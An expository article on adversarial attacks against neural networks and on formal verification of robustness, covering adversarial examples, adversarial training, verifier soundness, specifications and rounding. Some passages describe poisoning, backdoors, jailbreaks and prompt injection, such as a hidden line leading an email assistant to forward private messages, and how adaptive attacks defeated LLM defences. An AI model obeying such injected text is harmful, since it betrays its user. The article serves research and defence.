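# Designing Machine-Learning Systems That Can Be Analyzed and Verified Against Hostile Inputs

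## Neural networks, hostile inputs and security by design

Machine learning builds software by fitting a mathematical function to examples instead of writing out rules. Spam filters, malware detectors, face recognition and chatbots all work this way, and all of them take input from people who may want them to fail. Adversarial machine learning is the study of such attacks and the defences against them. Most defences so far have been repairs, in which an engineer changes the system to stop a known attack and someone then finds a new one. Security by design is a stricter standard that requires builders to make a system in which a stated class of attacks cannot succeed, and to be able to show why.

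### How a neural network classifies

Most of the systems in question are neural networks. A network takes a list of numbers as its input; for a picture, these are brightness values, one for each colour of each pixel. A layer of the network computes many weighted sums of those numbers, adds a constant to each sum, and then applies a simple nonlinear step. The commonest such step in the networks that concern us is the ReLU, the function max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. In symbols, a layer computes

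h = max(0, Wx + b),

where x is the input, W the table of weights and b the list of constants. Take a single sum with weights 2 and −3 and constant 1. On the inputs 1 and 0.5 it comes to 1.5, and the ReLU leaves that alone. On the inputs 0 and 1 it comes to −2, and the ReLU returns 0. The next layer does the same with h, and the last layer gives one score for each possible label. The label with the highest score is the network's answer.

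To train a network, engineers choose a loss function, which measures how wrong the network's scores are on labelled examples, and a computer repeatedly adjusts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The computer finds that direction by calculating a gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. Success is usually measured by clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test inputs that the network classifies correctly. This procedure usually assumes that future inputs will come from the same distribution as the training examples, as Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) note in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, but an attacker has no reason to choose inputs that fit this assumption.

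### An adversarial example in numbers

A digital image usually stores each colour of each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255. A limit of 8/255, common in this research, lets an attacker change each number by up to 8, so a value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, allowed changes of up to 16 because people see these only as slight noise, if at all.

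*Adversarial Robustness*, a 2018 conference tutorial by Mądry and Kolter, gives an example that has become standard. A network labels a photograph "pig" with 91% confidence. An attacker computes a noise pattern to fool the network, multiplies it by 0.005 and adds it to the photograph. The network then labels the result "airliner" with 99% confidence, though a person still sees the same pig. If the pattern's values lie between −1 and 1 and brightness runs from 0 to 1, no brightness value changes by more than 0.005, which is little more than one step out of 255 and far below the limit of 8.

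Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, discovered this weakness in deep networks and named such inputs adversarial examples. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would produce a chosen label, and made a well-known image classifier label a series of different pictures "ostrich" with an average distortion of 0.0065. They also showed why ordinary testing misses the problem. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made images of handwritten digits hardly readable, but 51% were still classified correctly. Computed changes about a sixteenth of that size reduced accuracy to 0%.

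The idea appeared earlier in spam filtering. In 2004, Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues modeled the contest between spammer and filter as a game in which every feature the spammer has to change in a message reduces the spammer's gain.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a single weighted sum to explain why such small changes matter. Suppose the attacker may change each of n input values by at most ε. To increase the sum the most, the attacker raises every value with a positive weight by ε and lowers every value with a negative weight by ε. If the weights have average size m, the sum increases by εmn. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has n = 150,528 values, so with ε = 8/255 and m = 0.01 the sum increases by about 47. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and would typically move the sum by about 0.12 if every weight had size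 0.01.

Goodfellow and his co-authors argue that, over short distances, a neural network behaves roughly like a weighted sum of its inputs. Their attack computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input image instead of the weights, then moves each pixel value by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. This takes about as much computation as one training step on that image.

Attackers often don't need access to the network they are targeting, because an adversarial example computed for one network frequently fools another, even one trained on different data. Adversarial examples can also work through a camera. Kurakin and colleagues printed altered images on an office printer, photographed them with a phone and found that a large fraction still fooled the classifier, even though the attack was not designed to account for the camera. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical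 World* (2024) found instead that printing destroyed the changes made by such attacks. But when the attack took account of how the network responded to the photographed printout, changes of 2 to 16 steps reduced accuracy to zero in many cases.

### Where hostile inputs enter

Adversarial examples enter when a finished model is in use. Other hostile inputs enter earlier, or reach language models (networks that read and write text) as ordinary-looking words. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, sorts attacks by the stage at which they occur and by what the attacker controls. The table follows this scheme but replaces some of its terms with more common ones.

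| Kind | When it enters | What the attacker controls | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | In use | The input to classify | The pig that becomes an airliner |
| Poisoning | In training | Some of the training examples | Crafted emails that ruin a spam filter |
| Backdoor | In training and again in use | Training examples and later inputs | A small mark that switches the label of any image carrying it |
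| Jailbreak | In use | The user's own prompt | Wording that gets a chatbot to answer a request it normally refuses |
| Prompt injection | In use | A document, web page or email that the model reads | A hidden line telling an email assistant to forward private messages |

An attacker can poison a model with very little access to its training data. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made the SpamBayes filter useless while controlling 1% of its training messages. Backdoors are hard to find by testing because the model can behave normally on every input that lacks the trigger. In a prompt injection, the victim is the user. The attacker writes text that the model later reads on the user's behalf, and the model follows it as if the user had given the instruction.

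The last two rows of the table also have no equivalent of the 8/255 limit. A prompt or a web page can contain any text, which makes it much harder to say which inputs a guarantee should cover.

### What security engineers mean by design

Computer security faced a similar problem half a century ago. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, so it commissioned a study of how to stop a malicious user who had a legitimate account. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reports the findings of the study's expert panel. One existing practice was to have "tiger teams" of friendly attackers try to break in, then repair the flaws they found. Anderson objected that the result depends on the team's skill, so a failed attack does not show that the system is secure. The panel concluded that adding security to an existing system has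 little chance of working and that designers must build it in from the start.

Its central proposal was the reference monitor. This is a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to read, change or run something against a list of permissions. One can picture the list as a grid, with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and an entry such as READ or WRITE in each cell. Anderson set three requirements:

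1. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, since an attacker who can alter it can also switch it off.
2. Every access must go through it. If some group of programs may skip the check, those programs become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the same requirements.
3. It must be small enough for people to analyze and test completely. Otherwise there is no way to know that the check works in all cases.

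Anderson measured a commercial operating system of the day, GCOS III, against this standard. The hardware confined each program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran in a mode that suspended this confinement. The system had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to analyze completely, and penetration exercises had succeeded against it several times.

Suppose a large neural network does the monitor's job, such as deciding which files are malware. The requirement that every access pass the check is the easiest to satisfy, because ordinary software around the network can send every file through it. It is harder to satisfy with a chatbot that has only learned to refuse dangerous requests, because the same weights produce its refusals and its answers, with no separate check that anyone could force to run.

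A neural network can only partly meet the tamper-proofing requirement. An engineer can lock the finished weights against change, but those weights were learned from training data, so anyone who could poison that data could influence the mechanism before it was locked.

A large network fails the third requirement outright. One of the networks that Szegedy and colleagues attacked in 2013 already had about a billion weights. Size is only part of the problem. A training procedure set each weight and nobody assigned it a meaning, whereas a programmer wrote each instruction in GCOS III for a purpose that a reader can hope to recover.

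Anderson wanted a proof that the design was secure and then a demonstration that the built system matched the design. The permission grid makes this possible because it specifies exactly what the system should allow. There is no comparable specification of which arrangements of pixels show a pig, so anyone who wants to prove something about an image classifier must first find a narrower property to specify.

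Barreno and colleagues brought these concerns to learning systems in 2006. They classified attacks on learners, warned that testing against known attacks would lead to an arms race, and listed security proofs among the open problems. They also analyzed a simple detector that accepts any point within a fixed radius of the average of its training data and retrains on whatever it accepts. An attacker can shift the average by repeatedly placing new points at the edge of the accepted region. If the detector starts with N honest points, moving its centre by D radii takes at least N(e^D − 1) attack points. With 1,000 honest points, a shift of three radii takes at least 19,000. The bound holds even if the attacker knows the algorithm and its current state, and it does not depend on testing by a tiger team. But the detector is far simpler than the learners people used in practice.

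Two decades later the general question is still open. Vassilev and colleagues write that widely used learning algorithms have no security proofs like those in cryptography, and that defences tend to be ones that merely appear to work in practice. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked leaders in industry, government and civil society what mattered most for AI security, and formal verification of security properties came ninth. Today, researchers can prove results only for particular systems and carefully limited sets of inputs.

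### Robustness, verifiability and analyzability

Anderson's requirements combine several properties, but a learned system can have some of them without others. A system is robust to an adversary if its output stays acceptable whatever the attacker does within a stated threat model, which describes what the attacker wants, knows and can change. It is verifiable if a program can prove or disprove, in a practical amount of time, that the system meets a precise specification. It is analyzable if people can describe its workings briefly and faithfully enough to predict its behaviour on inputs they have not seen.

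A classifier that answers "cat" to every picture is perfectly robust, and this is easy to prove because no change to the picture alters the answer. But it is useless, with a clean accuracy of only 10% on a test set with ten equally common kinds of object. Any robustness figure therefore needs an accuracy figure next to it.

A small decision tree can be easy to analyze without being robust. For example, a spam filter might block a message if the sender is unknown and the text has more than three exclamation marks. Anyone can predict what it will do, so a spammer can evade it by using fewer exclamation marks. Goodfellow and colleagues measured the same weakness in a classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s with a single weighted sum. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when each pixel could change by up to a quarter of the brightness range, which is visible but leaves the digits readable.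 This classifier can also be verified, because a short formula gives the worst possible change exactly, but the verification shows that it isn't robust.

A network can also be more robust than anyone can prove. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues trained a network on images that an attack had altered to be as damaging as possible. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the network still classified 46% correctly under the strongest attacks they tried. They acknowledged that nobody can be certain an attack has found the worst input, so a better attack could lower that figure.

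Such robustness also declines when the changes are larger than those used in training. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (2020) reports that a network trained against changes of 8/255 correctly classified 87% of unaltered images, but only 53% under attack at 8/255, 18% at 16/255 and 1% at 32/255.

A proof need not bring understanding. A verifier may establish that no change within 8/255 will make a network classify a particular photograph of a pig as an airliner, even though nobody can explain how the network recognizes pigs or predict what it will do with the next photograph.

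## What it means to withstand an adversary

For a classifier, robustness has an exact definition. Write f(x) for the label that a network gives to an input x, and S(x) for the perturbation set of x, which contains every altered version of x that the attacker may submit. The network is robust at x if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in S(x).

Robustness is hard to establish because it must hold for every input in the perturbation set. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 values. If an attacker may move each value up or down by up to 8 steps, each has up to 17 possible settings, and the photograph's perturbation set contains up to 17^3072 images. That number has 3,780 digits, so nobody can test the images one by one. A network also cannot learn robustness from data alone, as Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues point out in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming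 Language Challenge* (2025), because the definition covers inputs that appear in no dataset.

A network can also be robust at a photograph it labels wrongly. Robust accuracy is therefore the fraction of test images for which the network gives the correct label to every image in the perturbation set.

### Worst case and average case

Ordinary testing measures an average. Suppose that one image in a billion in S(x) fools the network. A tester who draws a million of them at random has a 99.9% chance of seeing no error at all, but an attacker needs only one. With y as the correct label of x, and averages taken over the test inputs, the two kinds of error are

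average-case error = average of (share of x′ in S(x) with f(x′) ≠ y)

worst-case error = average of (1 if any x′ in S(x) has f(x′) ≠ y, otherwise 0).

In this example x adds a billionth to the first average and 1 to the second.

Coping with natural shifts in data is a different ability. A network trained on photographs taken in sunshine may do worse in fog, and engineers can measure how much worse by testing it on foggy photographs. An attacker's changes, unlike fog, depend on the network's weights, which is why small computed changes can do more damage than heavy random noise. Robustness to an attacker doesn't guarantee good results in fog, since fog can change pixel values by far more than 8/255.

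### One input or all inputs

The definition above is local because it applies to the area around a single input. A network with a true robust accuracy of 70% on 10,000 test images is robust at 7,000 of them. For new images, this figure is only a statistical estimate.

Global robustness would require a classifier to give the same label to any two inputs within a distance ε of each other. Over all possible images, only a classifier that gives every image the same label can meet this condition, so no useful classifier can. If a photograph of a pig is blended into one of an airliner in steps smaller than ε, a classifier that labels the two photographs differently must change its label at some step, and the images before and after that step are less than ε apart.

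Researchers therefore relax the condition by accounting for the network's confidence. One version requires that no small change alter the label of any input the network classifies with high confidence. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) finds that this can still be too strict, and proposes that two nearby inputs need to share a label only if the network is highly confident about both. This second version suits systems in which a person reviews the low-confidence cases. Both versions are harder to prove than local robustness because a verifier has to compare two varying inputs instead of following one.

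### Perturbation sets

Most research on images uses one of three perturbation sets. Two are named after the distance measures ℓ∞ ("L-infinity") and ℓ2.

| Set | What the attacker may do | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ with limit ε | Change every value, each by at most ε | A large change to even one pixel |
| ℓ2 with limit ε | Change any values, if the squares of the changes add up to at most ε² | Slight changes to every value that add up to too much |
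| Patch | Put anything at all inside one small region, like a sticker | Any change outside that region, however faint |

On CIFAR-10, with brightness running from 0 to 1, common limits on the size of a change are 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2. Adding 8/255 to all 3,072 values meets the ℓ∞ limit but produces an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 limit. Changing one value by 0.5 meets the ℓ2 limit but is about 16 times the ℓ∞ limit. Each limit allows changes that the other forbids, so a network that is robust under one may fail under the other.

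All three sets leave out some changes that people hardly notice. Shifting a photograph of a zebra one pixel to the left can change the values along the edges of the stripes by most of the brightness range. The zebra looks the same, but the new image is far outside all three. For text, researchers have to define other sets, such as every version of a sentence with a few words replaced by synonyms.

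### When distance and meaning disagree

The definition of robust accuracy relies on every image in S(x) having the same correct label as x. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied what happens when this is false. Every image has a smallest change that would make people label it differently. If ε is larger than that change, a robust network must mislabel some images. If ε is smaller, the guarantee leaves out larger changes that people would ignore.

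They illustrate this with a photograph of a goldfinch. Replacing the bird with a pineapple can change the image by exactly the same ℓ2 distance as covering it with faint random noise. A better distance measure would solve the problem, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that building a perfect one is as hard as building a perfect classifier, because anyone who had it could label a new image correctly by finding the nearest labelled example.

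One experiment used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and a network with proven robustness. For 87% of the test images, the proof guaranteed that no change of up to 0.4 of the brightness range per pixel could make the network give a wrong answer, assuming the original label still applied. The researchers altered digits within that limit, 100 with a program and 50 by hand, and asked people what they saw. At least 70% of the people agreed on a new digit for 37% of the program's images and 88% of the handmade ones. The network's answers matched the people's on 63% of the program's images and 12% of the handmade ones. The proof was correct, but the changes it covered included some that turned one digit into another.

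Training for robustness made this kind of error more common. Among digits altered within a limit of 0.3 but enough to change their meaning, an ordinary network's labels matched people's on 33%, while those of a network trained to resist changes of that size matched on none.

Other tasks have no original input from which to measure a distance. KataGo is a program that plays the board game Go better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained opponents only to defeat KataGo, and these won more than 97% of their games against it at superhuman settings. They won by drawing KataGo into positions where it made serious blunders, most often failing to protect a large ring-shaped group of stones, rather than by playing Go well. Human experts learned the same strategy and beat the program without a computer's help. Every move was legal,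 so no ε separates these games from ordinary ones. A guarantee would have to cover every sequence of moves open to an opponent.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried three defences in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*: training on hand-built examples of the dangerous positions, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of network. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained opponents beat all three defences, mostly with variations on the same strategy. Go ought to be an easy case, since its rules are exact and the program's average play is superhuman.

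### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training, the method that Mądry and colleagues used, builds the worst case into the training procedure. It looks for weights θ that keep the average loss small even after the attacker has made the most damaging change available:

minimize over θ: average over (x, y) of [ maximum over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with no value of δ larger than ε in size.

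Here δ is the attacker's change and L is the loss. This is a min-max problem, because the defender minimizes a quantity that the attacker maximizes. In practice, a computer searches for a damaging change to each image in a batch, adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images, and repeats. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports that the search usually takes ten steps on CIFAR-10, so each round of training requires about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. The search may miss the true maximum, so adversarial training does not guarantee robustness.

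RobustBench, a public leaderboard, compares the resulting networks using AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. An ordinary network on the leaderboard classifies 94.78% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly and 0% under attack at 8/255. The leading network, from Bartoldson and colleagues, classifies 93.68% of unaltered images correctly and 73.71% under the same attack. Training it took 300 million synthetic images, while CIFAR-10 itself has 50,000 training photographs. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks it first.

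Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, reports a higher figure of 75.28% for the most robust network, but this is its accuracy under AutoAttack alone. RobustBench lists its best known robust accuracy as 73.10%, because another attack lowered the accuracy further. Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, report 76.63% for a network trained without adversarial examples, but this result isn't directly comparable with the leaderboard. The network's calculation starts from random values, so the same image can receive different answers on different runs, and they tested it with a version of AutoAttack made for such networks.

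Bunzel mainly examines the drawbacks of robustness. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks average 93.65% accuracy on unaltered images, while the best ordinary network scores 99.5%. When there is no attack, the robust networks therefore make almost 13 times as many errors on average. Part of the difference comes from the type of network, but robust networks still do worse on average than ordinary ones of the same or a similar type.

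More computing power alone is unlikely to make models as robust as humans. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to the results of many training runs and predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%. They estimated that matching human performance would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 GPUs.

Some of the remaining errors occur because a small change in pixel values can alter what an image shows. Three members of Bartoldson's team and the language model GPT-4 examined the 2,629 altered images that the team's best network got wrong. The team concluded that 727 no longer fitted their original label, because some showed nothing recognizable and others clearly showed a different object. Without those images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49%. The judges were few and not independent, but the result casts doubt on the usual assumption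 that changes of 8/255 do not alter what such small photographs show.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, propose a geometric explanation for the other errors. They measured the number of independent directions in which the images of one class vary. For real photographs of one kind of object in CIFAR-10, the number was about 10. For the images that an ordinary network confidently assigns to one class, it was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, and most of those images look like noise to a person. If the images that a network labels "cat" extend in nearly every direction, some of them will be close to any photograph of a dog. Across 18 networks, the number tended to be lower for more robust networks, but it was still about 250 for the most robust ones. This correlation doesn't establish that reducing the number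 would make a network robust.

### The record of broken defences

All these robust accuracies are upper bounds, as Salvatore and colleagues note. RobustBench now lists Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network at 44%, down from 46%. Another network on the leaderboard fell from 71.28% under AutoAttack to 64.20% when researchers added adversarial examples computed on a related network.

Other defences have failed almost completely. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference. The designers of each had argued, without proof, that it would hold against an attacker with full access to the network. Seven made the network's gradient useless to an attacker. This stopped the standard attacks, which follow the gradient, but the adversarial examples still existed.

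Athalye and colleagues designed new attacks on seven defences, staying within each defence's own threat model. The attacks overcame six defences completely and one partly. Accuracy under attack fell to 9% or less for the six, measured without the adversarial training that some designers had added, and to 55% for the seventh, a defence for MNIST. Two other defences in the study used forms of adversarial training, and one of them, from Mądry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy under attack.

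Seven years later, the same thing happened with language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The original evaluations had mostly reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but they used fixed lists of known attacks or general-purpose methods with little computing power. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and also held a competition with more than 500 human participants. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

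Two of the 12 defences are designed to keep a model focused on its user's request. One marks the trusted text, and the other repeats the request after the untrusted text. Attacks from a fixed set succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but adapted attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences. A fixed test is weaker than the tiger teams Anderson objected to in 1972, because a tiger team could change its methods.

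A defender has to show that no attack succeeds, because an attacker needs only one that does. A short argument about the whole perturbation set can sometimes settle the matter without running an attack. Carlini (2024), in *yet another broken defense*, discusses a defence that supposedly kept an accuracy of over 60% on MNIST when every pixel could change by up to 0.5, and calls this mathematically impossible. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, an attacker can set every pixel to 0.5, which turns every digit into the same grey square. The network's answer for that square will be wrong for about nine images in ten, so its robust accuracy can't be much above 10%.

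A defender can sometimes prove that no attack within the perturbation set will change the model's answer. Suppose the correct label's score is at least 3 points higher than every other label's, and no change in the set can reduce any of those leads by more than 2 points. The answer then stays the same under every attack within the set, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. Athalye and colleagues left two defences out of their study because those defences came with such proofs.

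## What it means to verify a network

A verifier takes a network f and a specification. The specification has two parts: a precondition P, which describes the inputs in question, and a postcondition Q, which describes the acceptable outputs. The verifier must decide whether

Q(f(x)) holds for every x that satisfies P(x).

A verifier searches for a counterexample, an input that satisfies P but whose output violates Q. If it finds one, it returns that input, and anyone can confirm the violation by running the network on it. If it rules out all such inputs, it has proved the property.

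Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, give an example small enough to work by hand. The network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and computes

b₁ = x₁ − x₂, h₁ = max(0, b₁), b₂ = −2h₁, h₂ = max(0, b₂),

with h₂ as its output. Suppose that x₁ lies between 2 and 3 and x₂ between −1 and 1, and that the output must never fall between 0.25 and 0.5. Under these conditions b₁ is at least 1, so h₁ is also at least 1 and b₂ is at most −2. The last ReLU turns this into 0. The output is therefore 0 for all of the infinitely many allowed inputs, and the property holds.

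### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it proves or disproves every property it accepts as input. Many tools lack one or both of these qualities.

VNN-COMP is an annual competition for verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a deliberately minimal entrant, SuperSimple, whose method is sound but incomplete. It first attacks the network in search of a counterexample. If that fails, it computes limits that the outputs cannot exceed, and returns "unknown" if the limits are too loose to prove the property. For example, if an output never exceeds 4.8 but its computed limit is 5.2, SuperSimple can't prove that the output stays below 5.

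Another entrant, SobolBox, runs the network on many sample inputs, searches near the most extreme results for more extreme ones, and treats the range it has found as the full range of outputs. That range can be too narrow but never too wide, so a violation may lie outside it. SobolBox's developer therefore describes its proofs as "high-confidence but unsound". The tool is also incomplete, because it answers some questions with "unknown".

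Completeness, the guarantee that a verifier will eventually answer every question, is useful only with soundness, the guarantee that any property it declares proved is true. A program that declares every property proved is complete but not sound. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, is designed to be both for ReLU networks. Its developers report in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, that its computed limits always contain the true outputs and that it always reaches a yes or a no if it has enough time. In practice, users set a time limit, and even a complete verifier may reach it without an answer.

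### Testing, cryptographic proof and official approval

Testing can disprove a property by finding a counterexample, but it cannot prove that a property holds for a set of inputs too large to test in full. Testing has the advantage of running the network on its actual software and hardware, whereas most verifiers analyze a mathematical description of it.

Cryptographers use the word "proof" differently. A company that runs a model on its own servers can give customers a cryptographic proof that a particular answer came from a particular model, without revealing the weights. This guards against the company secretly substituting a cheaper model. It does not show that the answer is right, so a valid proof could accompany the label "airliner" on a picture of a pig.

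Official approval is a decision people make about a whole product, including its purpose and what happens when it fails. A verified property can be part of the evidence, but may cover only a small part of what the product does.

### What a specification can express

Verifiers accept conditions that someone can write as formulas over a network's inputs and outputs. Four common kinds are:

| Property | Precondition | Postcondition |
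|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Every pixel value is within 8/255 of its value in a given photograph | The correct label has the highest score |
| Monotonicity | One input is larger than another | The larger input does not get the smaller output |
| Control rule | Another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching | The network does not advise "clear of conflict" |
| Equivalence | Two networks receive the same input | Their outputs differ by at most a stated amount |

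Monotonicity matters, for example, when a network estimates how many records a database search will return. A search for customers aged 20 to 40 can't return fewer records than a search for those aged 20 to 30, so the network's estimate for the first search shouldn't be lower than its estimate for the second.

The control rule comes from ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each network takes five measurements, such as the distance and angle to the other aircraft, and scores five possible pieces of advice, of which the system issues the one with the lowest score. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that the engineers who designed the collision-avoidance software wrote the rules. To verify this rule, a user gives an interval for each measurement and requires that "clear of conflict" not have the lowest score. A proof then covers every encounter within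 those intervals, whereas a robustness proof covers only inputs close to one recorded example.

No verifier can check the rule "recognize every pedestrian", because pedestrians have no exact definition in pixels. The inputs that a network will receive in use also lack an exact definition. Cordeiro and colleagues note that researchers usually approximate them with small regions around the training examples. A proof for those regions does not cover a pedestrian seen from an unfamiliar angle.

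Researchers can partly avoid this problem by using a second network to produce the pictures. One VNN-COMP benchmark includes a network that draws a road scene from the distance to the vehicle ahead and four values that vary the surroundings. Another network estimates the distance from the picture. A verifier treats the pair as a single network and checks that the estimate stays close to the distance given to the drawing network. The resulting proof concerns vehicles and distances instead of pixels, but it applies only to scenes that the drawing network can produce, and it is correct about those scenes only if the network draws vehicles at the right distance.

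### The gap between an input's meaning and its encoding

Networks process numbers, but the rules people care about concern things like sentences, switches and cars. Cordeiro and colleagues call this mismatch the embedding gap. For example, an input might have only two possible values, "yes" and "no", encoded as 1 and 0. An exact specification would make the verifier consider both cases separately. Ten such inputs have 1,024 combinations, and thirty have more than a billion. Users therefore usually allow every value from 0 to 1. If the verifier proves the property for this larger set, the proof also covers "yes" and "no". But if it returns a counterexample at 0.97, that input has no meaning, and the property may still hold for all the real inputs.

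Text has the same problem. In a VNN-COMP benchmark called safeNLP, a language model converts each sentence into numbers, and a small classifier decides, for instance, whether a user is asking if they are talking to a machine. The researchers reworded each sentence in many ways and took the smallest 30-dimensional box that contains all the rewordings. Many points in the box correspond to no sentence, and a rewording that the researchers did not think of may lie outside it.

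Daggitt (2026), in *Formal Verification of Neural-Cyber-Physical systems*, shows how to get from a rule about the world to one about a network. A car drives along a road whose edges are at −3 and 3. At each step the crosswind changes by at most 1, and the position sensor is wrong by at most 0.25. The network receives the latest sensor reading x and the previous reading y, and returns a change in the car's sideways velocity. The goal is to prove that the car never leaves the road. It is enough for the network to satisfy

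|f(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25 whenever |x| ≤ 3.25 and |y| ≤ 3.25.

To see why, let p be the car's present position and q its previous one. The car has just moved by p − q, and its next move will be the same except for the network's correction and the change in the wind. Its next position is therefore

2p − q + f(x, y) + change in wind.

Using the readings x and y in place of p and q introduces an error of at most 0.75, three times the sensor's maximum error. The car's next position is then less than 1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3 from the middle of the road. The same argument applies at every later step, so a car that starts safely stays on the road forever.

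The network itself takes readings rescaled from the range −4 to 4 into the range 0 to 1, so that 3.25 becomes 0.90625. With x₀ and x₁ as the rescaled readings and y₀ as the output, one of the two questions for the verifier is whether

16x₀ − 8x₁ + y₀ ≤ 2.75

is possible when both readings lie between 0.09375 and 0.90625. The other question covers violations in the opposite direction. Nothing in these formulas shows that they concern a road, and an engineer who rescaled the readings incorrectly would get a valid proof of the wrong claim. Daggitt and collaborators built a specification language, Vehicle, that does this translation automatically. It also passes the result to a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical arguments such as the one about the car.

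### A common language for specifications

Most verifiers read networks in the ONNX format and specifications in the VNN-LIB format. A VNN-LIB query describes a counterexample instead of the desired property. To prove that one score always exceeds another, a user asks for an input on which it does not. The answer "unsat" means no such input exists, so the property holds, while "sat" means the verifier has found one.

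*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) lists serious faults in the first version of VNN-LIB. It had no formal grammar, so different verifiers accepted incompatible variants. It did not define exactly what a query meant, so it was impossible to prove that a verifier answered the right question. It also allowed only one network with one input and one output. To check monotonicity, which involves two runs of the same network, users had to merge two copies into a new file, so they verified a different file from the one they deployed.

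Version 2.0 has a formal grammar and gives every query an exact meaning. Roy and colleagues wrote out both in a proof assistant to check that they are consistent. A query can now refer to several networks, several inputs and outputs, and values inside a network. It can also declare that two networks are the same, or that they share a structure but have different weights, as when an engineer compares a network with a retrained version. A verifier can then reuse results about one network for the other. All benchmarks in the main track of the 2026 competition had specifications in this version.

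The new standard still depends on ONNX, which has no formal definition. Roy and colleagues dealt with this by listing what VNN-LIB needs from any network format and leaving each format to supply it. Until someone defines ONNX precisely, the meaning of a query remains partly informal.

### When the computer rounds

Most verifiers calculate as if a network used real numbers, which have unlimited precision. Computers usually store each value in 32 bits and round after every operation. In this format, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216, because the next number that fits is 16,777,218. The calculation (1 + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216 therefore gives 0 instead of 1. If the computer does the subtraction first, it gets 1.

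An attacker can exploit this difference. Suppose a network contains this calculation, and later layers behave well when the result is 1 and badly when it is 0. A proof over real numbers covers only the good behaviour and misses the bad behaviour that the computer produces. Cordeiro and colleagues describe two attacks that exploit rounding. Jia and Rinard (2020) developed an algorithm that finds inputs for which rounding makes a certified network violate the certified property. Zombori and colleagues (2021) built networks with backdoors that a verifier cannot detect if it ignores rounding. Voráček and Hein (2023) showed that rounding can also produce false certificates in randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and derives a guarantee from the vote.

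In a network that nobody has tampered with, rounding errors are usually tiny and matter mainly when the proved margin is also tiny, but an attacker can search for such cases.

Verifying the rounded calculation directly is difficult because a network file does not fully determine it. ONNX does not fix the order of additions, and the order affects the result. Graphics processors add numbers in parallel, and some software libraries choose among several algorithms for the same layer while the program runs. Two computers can therefore produce slightly different outputs from the same file and input. Cordeiro and colleagues report that tools for verifying ordinary software, which could in principle check the low-level code, have difficulty handling the size and complexity of neural networks. Networks that use only whole numbers avoid some of these problems but require different verification methods.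 PyRAT's developers say it accounts for rounding when it runs on a CPU.

VNN-LIB 2.0 at least makes the assumption explicit by requiring a number type, such as 32-bit floating point, in each query. A user who chooses the special type "real" lets the verifier ignore rounding and accepts that the result may be unsound.

### Bugs in verifiers

Even a method that is sound in theory can give false proofs if its program contains a mistake. These are harder to detect than false counterexamples, which can easily be exposed by running the network on them, because a proof doesn't supply an input to test. Competition organizers have therefore included questions designed to catch such errors.

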